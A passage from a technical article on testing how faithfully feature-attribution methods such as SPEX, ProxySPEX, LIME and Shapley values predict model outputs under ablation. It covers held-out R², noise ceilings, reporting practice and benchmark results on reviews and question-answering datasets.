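| 8 | 256 | 16,128 | practically all |
| 11 | 2,048 | 16,128 | over 99.9% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 21,504 | 93% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 21,504 | 48% |
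| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,504 | 2% |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 21,504 | 0.002% |

The formula applies directly to the regression methods in the comparison, which used random training masks. SPEX's masks follow a pattern, but the overlap should be similar. Kang and colleagues note that their budget is an upper limit on the number of distinct masks, and is close to the actual number only for long inputs. They don't mention removing repeated masks or excluding training masks from the test.

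The overlap matters little for an additive surrogate. With 15 features, it has 16 adjustable numbers and thousands of distinct results to match, so it can't memorise them. A surrogate with many interactions can memorise more of them. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX kept on average 370 coefficients and 37% of the possible ones. Its score of 1.00 on these reviews shows that the coefficients describe the outputs almost exactly, but it is weak evidence that SPEX could predict outputs it hadn't seen. Comparisons on short inputs will tend to favour flexible surrogates over simple ones.

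Repeated masks can also make cross-validation unreliable. If the same mask appears in two of the five parts, the surrogate is fitted to some of the results used to test it, and the procedure may choose too weak a penalty.

If an input has only ten features, one can instead run the model on all 1,024 masks, fit the surrogate on a random half and test it on the other half. One can also calculate R² over all 1,024 masks, as in the definition, as long as one reports it as a measure of fit. (The limits on marginal attributions in the previous section are of this kind, so overlap between training and test masks doesn't undermine them.) With 15 features, discarding test masks that occurred in training is enough. With more than about 25 features, overlap is no longer a problem at these budgets.

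### The noise ceiling

So far f has been a fixed number for each mask. If the analyst samples answers from the model and computes f from them, the same mask can give a different result each time, and no surrogate can predict the difference. This limits the R² that even a perfect surrogate can reach.

Let f(m) now stand for the average output for mask m, and suppose that each run adds random noise with variance σ². A surrogate that predicts f(m) exactly still has an average squared error of σ². The measured outputs have variance Var(f) + σ², so the highest R² that one can expect is

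1 − σ² / (Var(f) + σ²) = Var(f) / (Var(f) + σ²)

In the two-word example, f had a variance of 1.5. With a noise variance of 0.5, the ceiling is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. An attribution that scores 0.60 therefore accounts for 0.60/0.75 = 80% of the predictable variation.

The ceiling can be low in realistic cases. Suppose f is estimated as the share of correct answers among ten samples, and its true value is near one half. The noise variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025. If the true value varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2, Var(f) is 0.04, and the ceiling is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.025), or about 0.62.

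To estimate the noise variance σ², one can run a few hundred masks twice and take half the average squared difference between the two runs. Averaging k runs per test mask divides the noise variance by k, so four runs would raise the ceiling in the two-word example from 0.75 to 0.92. Noise in the training runs makes the coefficients less accurate, but it doesn't set a fixed ceiling, because a larger mask budget can compensate.

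Logits and log-probabilities involve no sampling, so their ceiling is close to 1. Small differences remain because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. Tang and colleagues' accuracy measures varied by up to about 0.2 percentage points between runs of a method with no random component. The noise is usually larger when an ablation means training a new model, as in Ilyas and colleagues' work on training data, because training starts from random weights.

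### Averaging over inputs

Each input has its own R², and the usual summary is their mean, which a single bad input can dominate. If 19 inputs score 0.8 and one scores −15, the mean is 0.01 and the median is 0.8. The average of −710.85 mentioned earlier is an extreme case. It is best to report both the mean and the median, along with the number of negative scores, because a reader who sees only the mean would think that the method fails everywhere, and one who sees only the median wouldn't learn that it sometimes fails badly.

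A third answer comes from pooling the inputs, which means summing their squared errors and their variances and calculating a single R² from the totals. Suppose one input has variance 4 and squared error 1, and another has variance 0.1 and squared error 0.2. Their separate scores are 0.75 and −1, with a mean of −0.125, while the pooled score is 0.71. Pooling gives most weight to inputs on which the ablations changed the output a lot. Inputs on which f hardly varies have unstable scores, and an analyst who wants to leave them out should set the variance threshold before looking at the results.

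The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in R² for one input by drawing 1,000 masks with replacement from the 1,000 test masks, recalculating R², and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. This needs no new model runs, but it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test masks. Measuring how much the score depends on the training masks requires drawing new training masks and refitting.

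To get an interval for the average over a dataset, one resamples whole inputs instead of test masks. This interval is usually much wider than the one for a single input. If the predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed and the true R² is 0.8, 1,000 test masks give a standard error of about 0.01 for a single input, and 10,000 give about 0.004. But if scores differ between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.15, and there are 20 inputs, as in each length group of Kang and colleagues' reviews, the mean has a standard error of 0.034 with either number of masks.

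Spreading the same 20,000 test runs over more inputs, for example 100 with 200 masks each, would reduce the standard error to about 0.015. But each new input needs its own training masks, which take little compute with a budget of 64 and a lot with a budget of 27,648.

A comparison of two methods should use the same inputs and masks for both, and should bootstrap the difference between their scores. Some inputs are hard for every method, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation.

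### Software

The SPEX researchers released their code as a Python package, basics-lab's *Spectral Explainer*. The user writes a value function that takes a matrix of masks and returns the model's outputs. basics-lab now recommends the versions of SPEX and ProxySPEX in shapiq, a library for calculating Shapley values and interactions, because its developers maintain it more actively. Kang and colleagues had already used shapiq for some of the other methods in their comparison. They note that shapiq's benchmark covers only datasets with up to 20 features, where repeated masks can be a problem.

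The test needs little code, whichever package computes the attribution. The code draws a new random matrix of zeros and ones, passes it to the same value function, calculates the surrogate's predictions, and computes R².

The most likely mistake is to confuse kept features with removed ones. Kang and colleagues define their masks both ways within a few paragraphs, once with 1 for a removed feature and once with 0. Reversing the masks for a perfectly additive f turns an R² of 1 into −3, because every predicted deviation from the mean has its sign flipped. A quick check is to run the mask that should keep every feature and confirm that the output matches the model's output on the original input.

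### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which includes the output number, the feature unit, the replacement for missing features, the sampling budget and the random seeds. A held-out R² needs some further details. Even careful papers leave gaps: Butler and colleagues name Llama models with 8 billion parameters in their main text for two datasets, and one with 3 billion in their appendix for the same two. To let others reproduce a score, a report should state:

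- the exact model and numerical precision, the full prompt, and whether this model also wrote the text being explained
- the feature unit, the tool that split the input, the range of n, and any parts of the input that stay in every run
- the replacement for a removed feature, including the exact token and how many of them replace a long feature
- the output number, including whether it is a logit, a probability, a perplexity or a logarithm
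- the distributions of the training masks and test masks, the number of each, and the random seeds
- the number of distinct training masks for short inputs, and whether the test excluded them
- the fitting method, the settings tried, and the data used to choose between them
- the noise variance and the resulting ceiling, if repeated runs give different outputs
- the number of inputs, how the researchers selected them, and any that they left out
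- the mean and median R², the number of negative scores, and an interval that accounts for the choice of inputs

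## How each kind of attribution is turned into a prediction

Most attribution methods fit a simple surrogate function to the model's outputs on a set of masks and report its coefficients as scores. The test uses this whole function, including its constant, to predict f on new masks. The methods differ in which terms they allow in the function and how much weight they give each mask in the fit.

For marginal attributions, the fit is usually a weighted regression. It finds the constant c and the scores a₁, …, aₙ that minimise

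Σ w(m) · (f(m) − c − a₁m₁ − … − aₙmₙ)²

where w(m) is the weight of mask m. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that several well-known methods amount to a fit of this kind with different weights. Their list includes LIME, KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values) and occlusion, which alters one feature at a time.

In the two-word example, the weights only determine which masks have the large errors. There f is 2 with both words, −1 with either word alone and 0 with neither. In any additive surrogate, the predictions for "both" and "neither" have the same sum as the two single-word predictions. The model's outputs for these two pairs sum to 2 and −2, a difference of 4, so the sizes of the surrogate's four errors must add up to at least 4.

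### Banzhaf values and LASSO

Equal weights give the surrogate −1 + m₁ + m₂, which is off by 1 on every mask and whose slopes are the Banzhaf values. For n features, the constant is the mean of f minus half the sum of the Banzhaf values, which makes the average prediction equal the mean of f. Kang and colleagues estimate the Banzhaf values with ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalizes the squared size of the scores to keep noise in a small sample from inflating them.

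Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also draw masks uniformly, but they fit the surrogate with LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the scores. Their features are usually the sentences of a context given to a language model. Their value function is the log-odds of the original response, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. They prefer log-odds to probabilities because a linear function can predict values outside the range 0 to 1.

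With plenty of uniform masks, LASSO moves each Banzhaf value towards zero by the same amount and sets those smaller than that amount in magnitude to zero. ContextCite's scores are therefore close to the Banzhaf values of the log-odds, apart from this shrinkage. The shrinkage makes the scores somewhat less accurate for sentences that matter, but it removes a lot of noise from the scores of those that don't.

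This trade works well when few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the number of relevant sentences was often small even when the context was long. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and they fitted the surrogate with only 32 masks. Two sentences had nearly all of the effect, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so an additive surrogate suits this case well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same fitting procedure, also on the grounds that a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage.

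### LIME

LIME gives more weight to masks near the full input. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the original and σ is a width the analyst chooses. In the example, suppose the weight is 1 for both words, 1/2 for either word alone and 1/4 for neither. The weighted fit is −1.78 + 1.67m₁ + 1.67m₂, which is off by 0.44 on the full input and by 1.78 on the empty one, where errors count less. Its R² on uniform masks is 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the Banzhaf surrogate.

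The width σ determines how local the fit is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the cosine distance, which is 1 − √(k/n) for a mask that keeps k of n different words. With σ = 0.25, a mask that keeps 90% of the words has a weight of 0.96, and one that keeps half has a weight of 0.25. With σ = 1, the weights are nearly 1.00 and 0.92, so the weighting has little effect.

The distribution of the fitting masks acts as a second weighting. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many features to keep and then pick which ones, so every size of mask is about equally common. If masks are drawn uniformly instead, nearly all masks of a long input keep about half of the features and so receive nearly the same weight. This may explain why LIME and Banzhaf values scored within 0.02 of each other on 16 of 17 groups of inputs in Kang and colleagues' tests.

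LIME also limits the explanation to K features. It selects them with LASSO, then re-estimates their scores by weighted least squares without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage. All other features get a score of zero. The limit makes the explanation easier to read, but if fifty words each have a small effect, a surrogate with K = 10 leaves out at least forty of them. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME don't hold out masks for choosing settings and testing the fit, so the surrogate can overfit a small sample.

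### Shapley values

KernelSHAP gives the largest weights to masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weighting that makes the regression return Shapley values. A mask that keeps k of n features has the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, k) · k · (n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of masks of that size. With 100 features, the 96% of masks that keep between 40 and 60 of them receive only about 8% of the total weight. Masks that keep at most five features, or remove at most five, receive about 45%. (These shares leave out the full and empty masks.)

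The formula divides by zero for the full and empty masks. Lundberg and Lee give these two masks infinite weight, so the surrogate must match f exactly on both. Its constant term is therefore f(none kept), and its scores must add up to f(all kept) − f(none kept).

In the two-word example, f is 0 when neither word is kept and 2 when both are, and the words have symmetrical roles. The surrogate is therefore 0 + m₁ + m₂. It makes no error on the full and empty inputs. For each word alone it predicts 1, but the model gives −1, so each error is 2. The total squared error is 4 + 4 = 8, and R² = 1 − 8/6 = −1/3. The best additive surrogate differs only in its constant, which is −1 instead of 0, and its R² is +1/3.

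The slopes agree because this input has only two features. Kang and colleagues express the Shapley value of feature i in Fourier coefficients:

Shapley value of i = −2 · Σ F(T) / |T|

The sum runs over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members. Its first term, −2F({i}), is the Banzhaf value, so the two values can differ only when f has interactions of order three, five and so on.

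Redundancy can make the Shapley surrogate much worse than a constant guess. Suppose a model can answer a question from any one of ten sentences, so f = 1 if at least one is present and 0 if all are missing. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 when half of the sentences are missing, while the true output is still 1. Almost every random mask keeps at least one sentence, so f hardly varies and the constant guess is nearly perfect. The Shapley surrogate scores about −280, and adding the best constant to its predictions would only raise that to about −25. The best additive surrogate scores only 0.01, but its score can't fall below zero. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so redundancy may have contributed to the very negative averages that Kang and colleagues found for SHAP.

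The argument for Shapley values is that they are the only additive attribution with three properties, as Lundberg and Lee prove. The scores add up to the model's output on the original input, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of the other features. None of these properties limits the prediction error when a mask removes half of the input. Kang and colleagues remark that Shapley values are only meant to sum to the output for the unmasked input.

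### Scores that do not come from ablations

Some attributions come from inside the model and need an extra step before they can predict f. One baseline that Cohen-Wang and colleagues test scores each sentence by its average attention weight. Another uses the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the sentence. These scores are never negative and are not in the units of f, so an analyst would have to fit a scale and a constant on some training masks to compute R². R² would then measure how close the attributions are to being proportional to the effects of removal.

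Other gradient methods keep the sign. Han and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients and three related methods also fit a linear function, but these methods match the slope of the model's output as the input changes continuously. The resulting function may be accurate for small changes but fail to predict the effect of removing a word.

### Do uniform test masks decide the winner in advance?

The faithfulness score measures squared error over uniform masks, which is the error that Banzhaf values minimise. A defender of Shapley values can fairly object that this choice of score determines in advance which marginal attribution will score best. The two-word example supports the objection. The table gives the R² of four additive surrogates on four distributions of test masks.

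| Surrogate | Each word kept with probability 1/2 | Each word kept with probability 2/3 | Each word kept with probability 0.9 | 90% of masks keep both words or neither, in equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf: −1 + m₁ + m₂ | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| LIME with halving weights: −1.78 + 1.67m₁ + 1.67m₂ | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.75 | −0.26 |
| Shapley: m₁ + m₂ | −0.33 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Single removals: −4 + 3m₁ + 3m₂ | −1.67 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −4.71 |

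Each surrogate comes first in one column. The column for 0.9 matters most for predicting the effect of small edits to a review. The surrogate based on single removals comes first in that column, although it fails badly on uniform masks, and the Banzhaf surrogate comes last.

Every prediction test needs some distribution of masks, and none is neutral. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem to this effect. If the model is more complex than a given kind of surrogate can express, then for any surrogate of that kind that is accurate on one set of inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of that kind could achieve. In the two-word example, the four errors for any additive surrogate add up to at least 4, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and a test that used only that mask would make the surrogate look bad.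 Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first saying which inputs it should hold for.

The theorem doesn't imply that all distributions are equally sensible, because it concerns the worst case, and the unfavourable set may contain inputs that nobody cares about. Uniform masks leave no setting to adjust and simplify the Fourier analysis, but they test the attribution on heavily damaged inputs. Analysts should state the distribution, choose it to suit the intended use, fit the attribution on the same distribution, and report results for at least one other. One easy alternative is to keep each feature independently with probability 0.7 or 0.9. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) shows that when features are kept independently, the fit still gives a score of zero to any feature that has no influence on f.

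Changing the distribution also changes the highest score that an additive surrogate can reach. In the example, this maximum rises from 0.33 when each word is kept with probability 1/2 to 0.90 when that probability is 0.9, mainly because few masks then remove both words. So the advantage of methods that include interactions could be smaller near the full input. Kang et al. and Butler et al. report R² only on uniform masks, so their scores don't show how much smaller it might be.

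### Listing every interaction up to a fixed order

The most direct way to include interactions is to give the surrogate a term for every set of up to ℓ features. Each term adds its coefficient to the prediction when all of its features are present. Tsai and colleagues study the family of weighted regressions that fit these coefficients. As with marginal attributions, the regression weights determine which method results.

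Equal weights give *Faith-Banzhaf*, the best predictor of its order on uniform masks. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared errors in the Fourier coefficients, so the best surrogate copies the model's own coefficients F(T) up to order ℓ. Converting them to scores for features that are present together gives

score of S = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T)

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain S and have at most ℓ members.

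The example's coefficients were −0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair. With ℓ = 2, the pair's score is 4 × 1 = 4 and each word's score is −2 × (−0.5 + 1) = −1. These scores reproduce the exact surrogate, −m₁ − m₂ + 4m₁m₂. With ℓ = 1, the sum no longer includes the pair, so each word's score returns to −2 × (−0.5) = 1.

*Faith-Shap* has the same terms but uses the KernelSHAP weights, including the infinite ones, so it must match f on the full and empty inputs. With ℓ = 1 it gives ordinary Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only member of the family that satisfies natural extensions of the standard Shapley axioms, including the rule that all the scores add up to f(all kept) − f(none kept). That rule holds if and only if the weights of the full and empty masks are infinite, and satisfying it moves Faith-Shap away from the best fit on uniform masks.

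The *Shapley-Taylor* index follows the same rule about the total but doesn't come from a regression. Each term below the top order is calculated from the effect of adding its features to an empty input. With ℓ = 2, for example, the score of a single word is f(that word alone) − f(nothing). Only the top-order terms depend on larger combinations, and they must account for everything the lower terms leave out.

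Tsai and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a team of 11 people. A team of fewer than two produces nothing. A larger team produces one unit per member, minus 0.2 units for every pair in it. The full team has 55 pairs, so its output is 11 − 11 = 0. Each person's individual score is 0 because one person alone produces nothing. All pairs must have equal scores, and these must add up to the full team's output, so they are also 0. The Shapley-Taylor surrogate therefore predicts zero for every team, although a team of five produces 3 units.

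On uniform masks, this surrogate has an R² of about −47. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the rule that generated the outputs, and its R² is about 0.87. Faith-Banzhaf has an R² of 0.97, the highest possible for a surrogate with pairs. The example is artificial, but it shows that including interactions doesn't guarantee a good predictor.

All three methods need a term for every possible set, and the number of sets grows quickly:

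| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 41,417,124,750 |

For an input of 1,000 features, Kang and colleagues use 43,008 masks, less than a tenth of the number of feature pairs. A regression with a penalty can be fitted with more unknowns than results, as in ContextCite, but the computation still has to include every term. With triples included, a plain regression table would have about seven trillion entries.

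When there are few enough features to list the sets, Kang and colleagues suggest applying LASSO directly to the Fourier terms. They find that this usually predicts better than the regressions behind Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. LASSO's penalty makes the choice between parity terms and presence terms matter, because a function that needs few terms of one kind may need many of the other. Without a penalty, either kind would give the same fit on the same masks, since both can express the same functions. Presence terms also amplify noise, because the factor (−2)^|S| turns an error of 0.01 in a triple's Fourier coefficient into an error of 0.08 in its score.

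### SPEX: finding interactions without listing them

SPEX assumes that few of f's Fourier coefficients are large (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small sets (low order). If both assumptions hold, a search can identify the few sets that matter without checking every set, much as a radio receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal.

The first step deliberately mixes the coefficients. SPEX draws b random rows of zeros and ones, each of length n, and combines them in all 2ᵇ ways to produce 2ᵇ masks. Kang and colleagues set b to 8, which gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs then produces 256 numbers, or bins. Each bin is the sum of the coefficients of a huge number of sets, an effect called *aliasing*. But since nearly all coefficients are close to zero, many bins contain only one large coefficient. The value of such a bin gives the coefficient's size,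 but doesn't yet identify the set it belongs to.

To identify the set, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with certain features flipped in every mask, kept where they were removed and removed where they were kept. This is called a *shift*. If the shift flips one feature, the coefficient of every set that contains it changes sign, and all other coefficients stay the same. Suppose a bin holds only the coefficient of "never" and "fails", which is 1. Flipping either word alone changes the bin to −1, while flipping "acting" leaves it at 1. Six shifts, one for each word of the sentence, would reveal the whole set.

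Flipping 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,000 shifts of 256 runs each. Flipping them in groups takes far fewer shifts. If the set has just one member, ten are enough. Each feature has a ten-digit binary number. The first shift flips every feature whose first digit is 1, the second flips every feature whose second digit is 1, and so on. The sign changes only when a shift flips the set's one member, so the pattern of sign changes gives that feature's number.

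*BCH codes*, designed to correct errors in digital transmission, extend this trick to sets with several members. They need about t · log₂ n shifts, where t is the number of errors the code can correct. The decoder starts from a message of n zeros, one for each feature, followed by the sign changes written as zeros and ones. The correct message would have ones at the positions of the set's members, so the decoder treats the zeros there as transmission errors and changes them to ones. Sign changes that noise has reversed also count as errors. Decoding is certain to succeed if the set's members and the reversed signs total at most t. Kang and colleagues use t = 5, so a set of three features leaves room for two wrong signs. When readings are so close to zero that their signs are doubtful, SPEX also tries decoding with the most doubtful signs reversed.

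SPEX can't at first decode some bins because they contain two or more large coefficients. It therefore repeats the procedure with C = 3 independent sets of random rows, so that coefficients that share a bin in one grouping will probably be in different bins in another. When SPEX decodes a coefficient, it estimates the size by averaging over the shifts and subtracts the result from the matching bin in all three groupings. This can leave only one large coefficient in a bin that SPEX couldn't decode before, which it can then decode. Kang and colleagues call this exchange between bins and coefficients *message passing*. It continues until SPEX finds no new coefficients. The surrogate is the sum of the parity functions found, each multiplied by its estimated coefficient.

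SPEX needs about C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n model runs in total. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 features, the code needs 55 shifts, which with the unshifted runs makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs. Flipping the features one at a time would take nearly 770,000 runs for 1,000 features. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the model can run on them in parallel, but SPEX can't use early results to choose better masks.

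SPEX can fail when f isn't sparse, because too many bins then hold several large coefficients and decoding can't start. Lowering b takes fewer runs but causes the same problem, since the coefficients share fewer bins. Kang and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for the full algorithm. They also report that the earlier sparse-transform algorithm it builds on failed on every problem in their paper, so SPEX depends on practical improvements as well as on the mathematics.

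### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

ProxySPEX replaces the coded masks with uniformly random ones and the decoder with gradient boosted trees, a standard machine-learning model. It records f for each mask and fits the trees to the results. A decision tree predicts f by checking one feature at a time, for example whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is, until it reaches a number. Boosting builds many such trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. A tree that checks three features in a row can represent an interaction of order three, so the method doesn't need to list the possible sets.

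These trees would already serve as a surrogate, but thousands of them are hard to read. ProxySPEX therefore converts them exactly into Fourier coefficients, working upwards from the ends of each tree. Where a tree checks feature i, write L(S) for the coefficient of a set S on the branch where i is absent, and R(S) for the one where it is present. The combined coefficients are

F(S) = (L(S) + R(S)) / 2 and F(S with i added) = (L(S) − R(S)) / 2

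A tree can reproduce the two-word example by checking "never" first and "fails" second. When "never" is absent, the output is 0 without "fails" and −1 with it, so the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty set and 0.5 for "fails". When "never" is present, the corresponding outputs are −1 and 2, so the coefficients are 0.5 and −1.5. Combining the two branches gives coefficients of 0 for the empty set, −0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair, as before.

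Each coefficient of the full model is the sum of that coefficient across the separate trees. A tree of depth d produces at most about 4ᵈ coefficients, so 500 trees of depth three could yield up to about 32,000. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. Dropping a coefficient changes the trees' predictions by a mean squared amount equal to the coefficient's square, by Parseval's identity, so removing thousands of tiny ones can change the predictions very little. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and captioned images. The optional last step refits the remaining coefficients on the training masks, which can correct errors that the trees introduced.

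### Does the hierarchy that ProxySPEX needs exist?

A tree first splits on the feature that most improves the prediction by itself, so it tends to find an interaction only if a smaller subset of the interacting features already has an effect. Butler and colleagues call f *hierarchical* if its large high-order coefficients come with large coefficients for subsets of the same features.

They measure this with the *direct subset rate*. For each of the k sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, they remove one member at a time and record the share of the resulting sets that are also among the top k. The rate is the average of these shares. If the top four sets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three each count as 1. The last counts as 1/2, because {1} is among the top four and {3} isn't, so the rate is 3.5/4 = 7/8.

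Butler and colleagues computed the rate for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using DistilBERT and CLIP. They ran SPEX on each input until its R² exceeded 0.9 and used the coefficients it found. The rate was above 80% for every k they tried. They also checked for a "staircase", meaning that a set can be built one member at a time with every intermediate set in the top k. Nearly all sets passed. Fewer met the strictest condition, that all subsets be in the top k, and their share fell somewhat as k grew.

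The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because single features can raise it. A single feature has only one smaller subset, the empty set, whose coefficient is the mean of f, so it counts fully whenever that mean is among the top k. If 80% of the top coefficients belonged to single features, the rate would be at least about 80% even if no interaction had any of its subsets on the list. An average over sets of two or more features would be more informative. The sample is also small, and neither model generates text.

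There are still mathematical reasons to expect some hierarchy. If a model needs three sentences together to answer a question, f has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three. If any one of the sentences is enough, the coefficient of the empty set is larger, but the other seven are still equal in size. Interactions that come from combined or repeated facts should therefore be hierarchical.

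A comparison of proxy models supports this more directly. On film reviews, Butler and colleagues replaced the boosted trees with LASSO, random forests and neural networks, all of which predicted f far worse. The same was true for an artificial function that included every subset of its interactions. Random forests also consist of decision trees, but they average trees fitted separately, which works poorly when f is a sum of several hierarchical parts.

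The boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function with sparsity but no hierarchy. The function had ten randomly chosen sets of five features, each with a random coefficient, and no coefficients for smaller sets. Checking up to four features of a set gives a tree no information about the output until it also checks the fifth. The tree therefore chooses its early checks by chance, and with many features it is unlikely to pick the right five. SPEX's decoder doesn't need the smaller sets, although with t = 5 it isn't guaranteed to recover a set of five if a sign is wrong.

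It is unclear how often real models behave like this artificial function, but a low R² on held-out masks would be a warning sign. Butler and colleagues caution that when the trees predict poorly, the interactions extracted from them may not represent the model.

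## How the score changes as inputs grow longer

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on inputs with between eight and about two thousand features. They sorted the 160 film reviews, which DistilBERT classified, by length into eight groups of 20, each covering roughly a doubling in word count. They also used 100 questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as features, and 100 from DROP, with words as features. Each DROP question is about a passage, and many require counting or arithmetic. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered both sets of questions.

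### Film reviews from eight words to two thousand

These are the average scores at their main setting (b = 8). The last column gives the average number of Fourier coefficients in SPEX's surrogate.

| Words | SPEX | Best method that lists interactions | LIME | SHAP | Coefficients in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 1.00 (order 4) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.98 (order 3) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 209 |
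| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 (order 2) | 0.67 | −0.25 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | none could run | 0.66 | −1.17 | 118 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | none could run | 0.63 | −3.94 | 114 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | none could run | 0.62 | −6.77 | 100 |
| 512–1,023 | 0.73 | none could run | 0.61 | −4.78 | 86 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | none could run | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |

SPEX has the highest score in every group except the second, but its score falls steadily as reviews get longer. Its lead over LIME grows from 0.17 on the shortest reviews to 0.26 at 32–63 words, then shrinks to 0.12 in the last two groups. SPEX scores lower on reviews of more than a thousand words than LIME does on reviews of fewer than 32 words.

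Methods that list every interaction can't be run on longer inputs because the number of terms grows too quickly. Kang and colleagues could compute fourth-order interactions only for inputs of up to 15 words, third-order interactions for up to 31, and pairwise interactions for up to 63.

Butler and colleagues (2026) write that SPEX matches the other interaction methods on short inputs but "uniquely retains this performance" as inputs grow to thousands of features. SPEX was the only interaction method in the comparison that could run on the longer reviews, but it didn't retain its performance, since its squared error grew from almost nothing to 29% of the variance of f.

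The abstract of the conference version of *SPEX* reports a lead over marginal methods of "up to 20%" for large inputs. This roughly matches the 0.21 at 64–127 words if the 20% means percentage points. A chart on Kang and colleagues' poster for the same conference appears to show slightly smaller leads for the five longest groups: 0.19, 0.16, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.09, where the table implies 0.21, 0.19, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.12. The pattern is the same in both, but the second decimal place isn't reliable.

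### Questions about documents and passages

The results for the Llama model are less regular.

| Dataset and length | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf, highest order run | Banzhaf values | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.84 (order 4) | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.72 (order 3) | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 (order 2) | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | could not run | 0.53 | −0.31 |
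| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 (order 2) | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 64–127 | 0.51 | could not run | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | could not run | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | could not run | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | could not run | 0.48 | −0.23 |

Faith-Banzhaf beats SPEX on HotpotQA questions with 16 to 63 sentences. At 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX kept 79 coefficients on average, while a complete list of single sentences and pairs has between about 530 and 2,000 terms. Using the complete list seems to be better when it is feasible. The margins are small, though, and 0.59 against 0.57 is effectively a tie with 100 questions spread over four groups.

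SPEX's lead over Banzhaf values nearly disappears on DROP passages of 256–511 words, where the scores are 0.48 and 0.44. SPEX's score recovers slightly in the next group, and it also rose from 0.51 to 0.67 between two shorter groups. Length alone would not make the score rise and fall this way. Each group contains different questions, and some probably depend on interactions more than others.

Marginal attributions score higher on longer inputs in both HotpotQA and DROP. The score for Banzhaf values rises from 0.38 to 0.53 on HotpotQA and from 0.29 to 0.48 on DROP, but falls from 0.84 to 0.59 on film reviews. Longer inputs are therefore not always less additive.

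### Why LIME's score falls on long reviews

For an additive surrogate, one can roughly separate the effect of missing terms from the effect of too few masks. An ordinary regression with n scores, fitted on N random masks, loses about

(1 − R²) · n / (N − n)

of its held-out R² to estimation error. For a review of 1,500 words and 43,008 masks, this is about 0.4 × 0.036, or 0.015. The best possible additive surrogate would therefore score about 0.60 on the longest reviews, where LIME and Banzhaf values both score 0.59. More masks would hardly help them. Single words really do account for less of the variance in the long reviews, about 60% compared with 84% in the shortest.

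Most of this fall happens among the shorter inputs. Banzhaf values lose 16 points between the first group and the third (32–63 words), and only another 9 over the remaining five groups, in which the length grows about thirtyfold.

It is hard to say how much of the fall comes from length itself, because the long and short reviews also differ in source and content. Eight of the 160 come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from critics' reviews, and most of these are presumably in the shortest group. The rest are user reviews from IMDb. A long review tends to summarize the plot, compare the film with others and state the same verdict several times, and repeating the verdict produces interactions.

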